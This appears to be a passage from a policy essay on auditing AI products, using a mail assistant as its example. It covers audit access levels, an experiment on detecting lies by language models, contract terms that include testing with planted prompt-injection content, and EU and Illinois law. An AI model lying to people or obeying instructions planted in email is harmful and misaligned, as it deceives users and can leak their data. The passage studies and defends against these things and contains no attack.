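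Some auditors think black-box access is adequate. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on mathbabe, a commercial black-box auditor is "not very impressed" with the paper it discusses and describes it as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. It claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the vendor gives auditors the same system as its customers.

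Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps by training small neural networks to carry out three auditing tasks with different amounts of access, data and computing power. They scored two of the tasks on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

1. In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's internals.
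2. In the second, the auditor had to detect a developer who secretly returned the model's response to a different input. With only the model's final predictions, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Each of three kinds of further access raised the score by 0.05 to 0.08 on average.
3. In the third, the auditor had to detect lies by a language model. With 3,000 conversations and no access to internals, the average score was 0.90. With only 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, it was 0.92, and with both 3,000 conversations and that layer it was 0.98.

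The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor hadn't trained on, and extra access made the result worse for some of them. None of the tasks involved prompt injection, so the scores don't apply to a mail assistant. But the results suggest that a buyer should ask what access a particular test needs before arguing for the maximum.

### Why vendors refuse, and what they can offer

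Companies that refuse access usually cite trade secrets and personal data. Leaked weights could also help people misuse the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that companies have become more secretive as competition has grown.

Casper and colleagues describe several arrangements between a bare chat window and a copy of the weights:

- An auditor sends white-box analyses to the developer's servers through an interface and gets the results back, but can't copy the weights.
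- The developer gives the auditor a mock version of the model and data. The auditor develops tests on it, and the developer runs them on the real system.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest bind the auditor, as they do in financial auditing.

The interface is harder to build than it sounds, because certain combinations of results may let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also argue that auditors may be less likely than the developer's employees to pass know-how to competitors, since competitors regularly try to recruit those employees.

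*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access: black-box with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information, and white-box with comprehensive information. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide how much access outsiders get, and often limit it to queries.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how limited outside access can be, even after a serious incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

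Most buyers are in an even weaker position, because a vendor that uses another company's closed model can't give them white-box access to it. The vendor can still share the system prompt, the list of tools and the logs from a test account, and provide a test copy with its own filters switched off. The buyer could use that copy to see how much the product depends on those filters, which would address one of Casper and colleagues' main complaints with little risk of exposing anyone's weights.

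### Why answers expire

A vendor's answer can be true when it is given and become false when the product changes. A new model may react differently to the same planted text, an edit to the system prompt may remove an instruction that a defence relied on, and a new tool may give an attacker a way to send stolen data out. Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) warns that an answer may already be out of date by the time the buyer starts using the product. The alliance publishes its own questionnaires, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

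Delays make vendor answers even less reliable, because a vendor could replace its model several times while a customer waits for a response or an update. In Ponemon Institute's survey, 60% of respondents said they wait between four months and more than a year for a vendor's response. Afterwards, 27% get updates on a vendor's risks only once a year, and 18% never get them.

Three contract terms address the problem most directly, and a fourth gives the vendor's original answers some legal force. The details below are examples for the mail assistant.

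| Term | What it should specify |
|---|---|
| Notice of change | 30 days' notice of a new model, tool, data source or model host, or of any reduction in safeguards, with new test results and a right to cancel |
| Incident notice | Notice within 72 hours when an attacker has controlled the assistant, even if no data left |
| Right to test | Permission to attack a test account with planted content, at agreed times, before launch and after every major change |
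| Accuracy of answers | The completed questionnaire forms part of the contract, and the vendor must correct any answer that becomes false |

A vendor may reasonably object that it can't wait 30 days to fix a dangerous flaw and can't announce every wording change in a system prompt. The contract can allow urgent fixes with notice afterwards, and require advance notice only for prompt changes that affect what the assistant may read or do. The vendor may also want to limit tests on shared servers, where a careless tester could disrupt other customers.

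The right to cancel matters because many risk managers can't act on what they learn. In RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's 2024 survey, 49% of programmes could block a new vendor over security concerns, but only 28% could end an existing contract. If the assessor lacks that authority, the company should decide before signing who has it. A right to cancel is less useful if the company can't work without the product, so the contract might also let the company switch off the new feature or keep the old model for a while.

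### What the law requires

Buyers can rely on the law for only a few of these protections. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These measures match the integrity and privacy columns of the grid fairly well. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but its general wording seems broad enough to cover instructions hidden in a stranger's email. It covers jailbreaks less clearly, because an authorised user may not count as an unauthorised third party.

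The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The CV-scoring system in David C's example would probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary mail assistant probably wouldn't, so the assistant's buyer would have to put similar requirements in the contract.

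Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies mainly to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), these developers must publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check every year that they comply with it. The full audit report goes to the state, and the public gets a redacted summary. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

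These audits will cover little of what the mail assistant's buyer wants to know. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The theft of one company's contracts through a planted email falls far below that threshold. The audits could still help with some supply-chain questions, because the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights against tampering and theft. From January 2027 the law also prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, so a developer's statements on those subjects should become somewhat more trustworthy.

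Mandatory incident reports have similar limits. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger California's reporting requirement because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A buyer that wants to hear about smaller incidents needs a broader definition in its contract.

Opponents of the Illinois audits also question how auditors will judge compliance. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, a representative of TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. Both could be right, since competent auditors may still reach different conclusions without a common standard.

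Congress could still change the Illinois requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet released the full text. On 1 December a state lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating how far federal law should override state rules, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Even if the Illinois law survives unchanged, the first audits are more than a year away, so a company that buys an assistant before then will have to rely on its own tests and contract.
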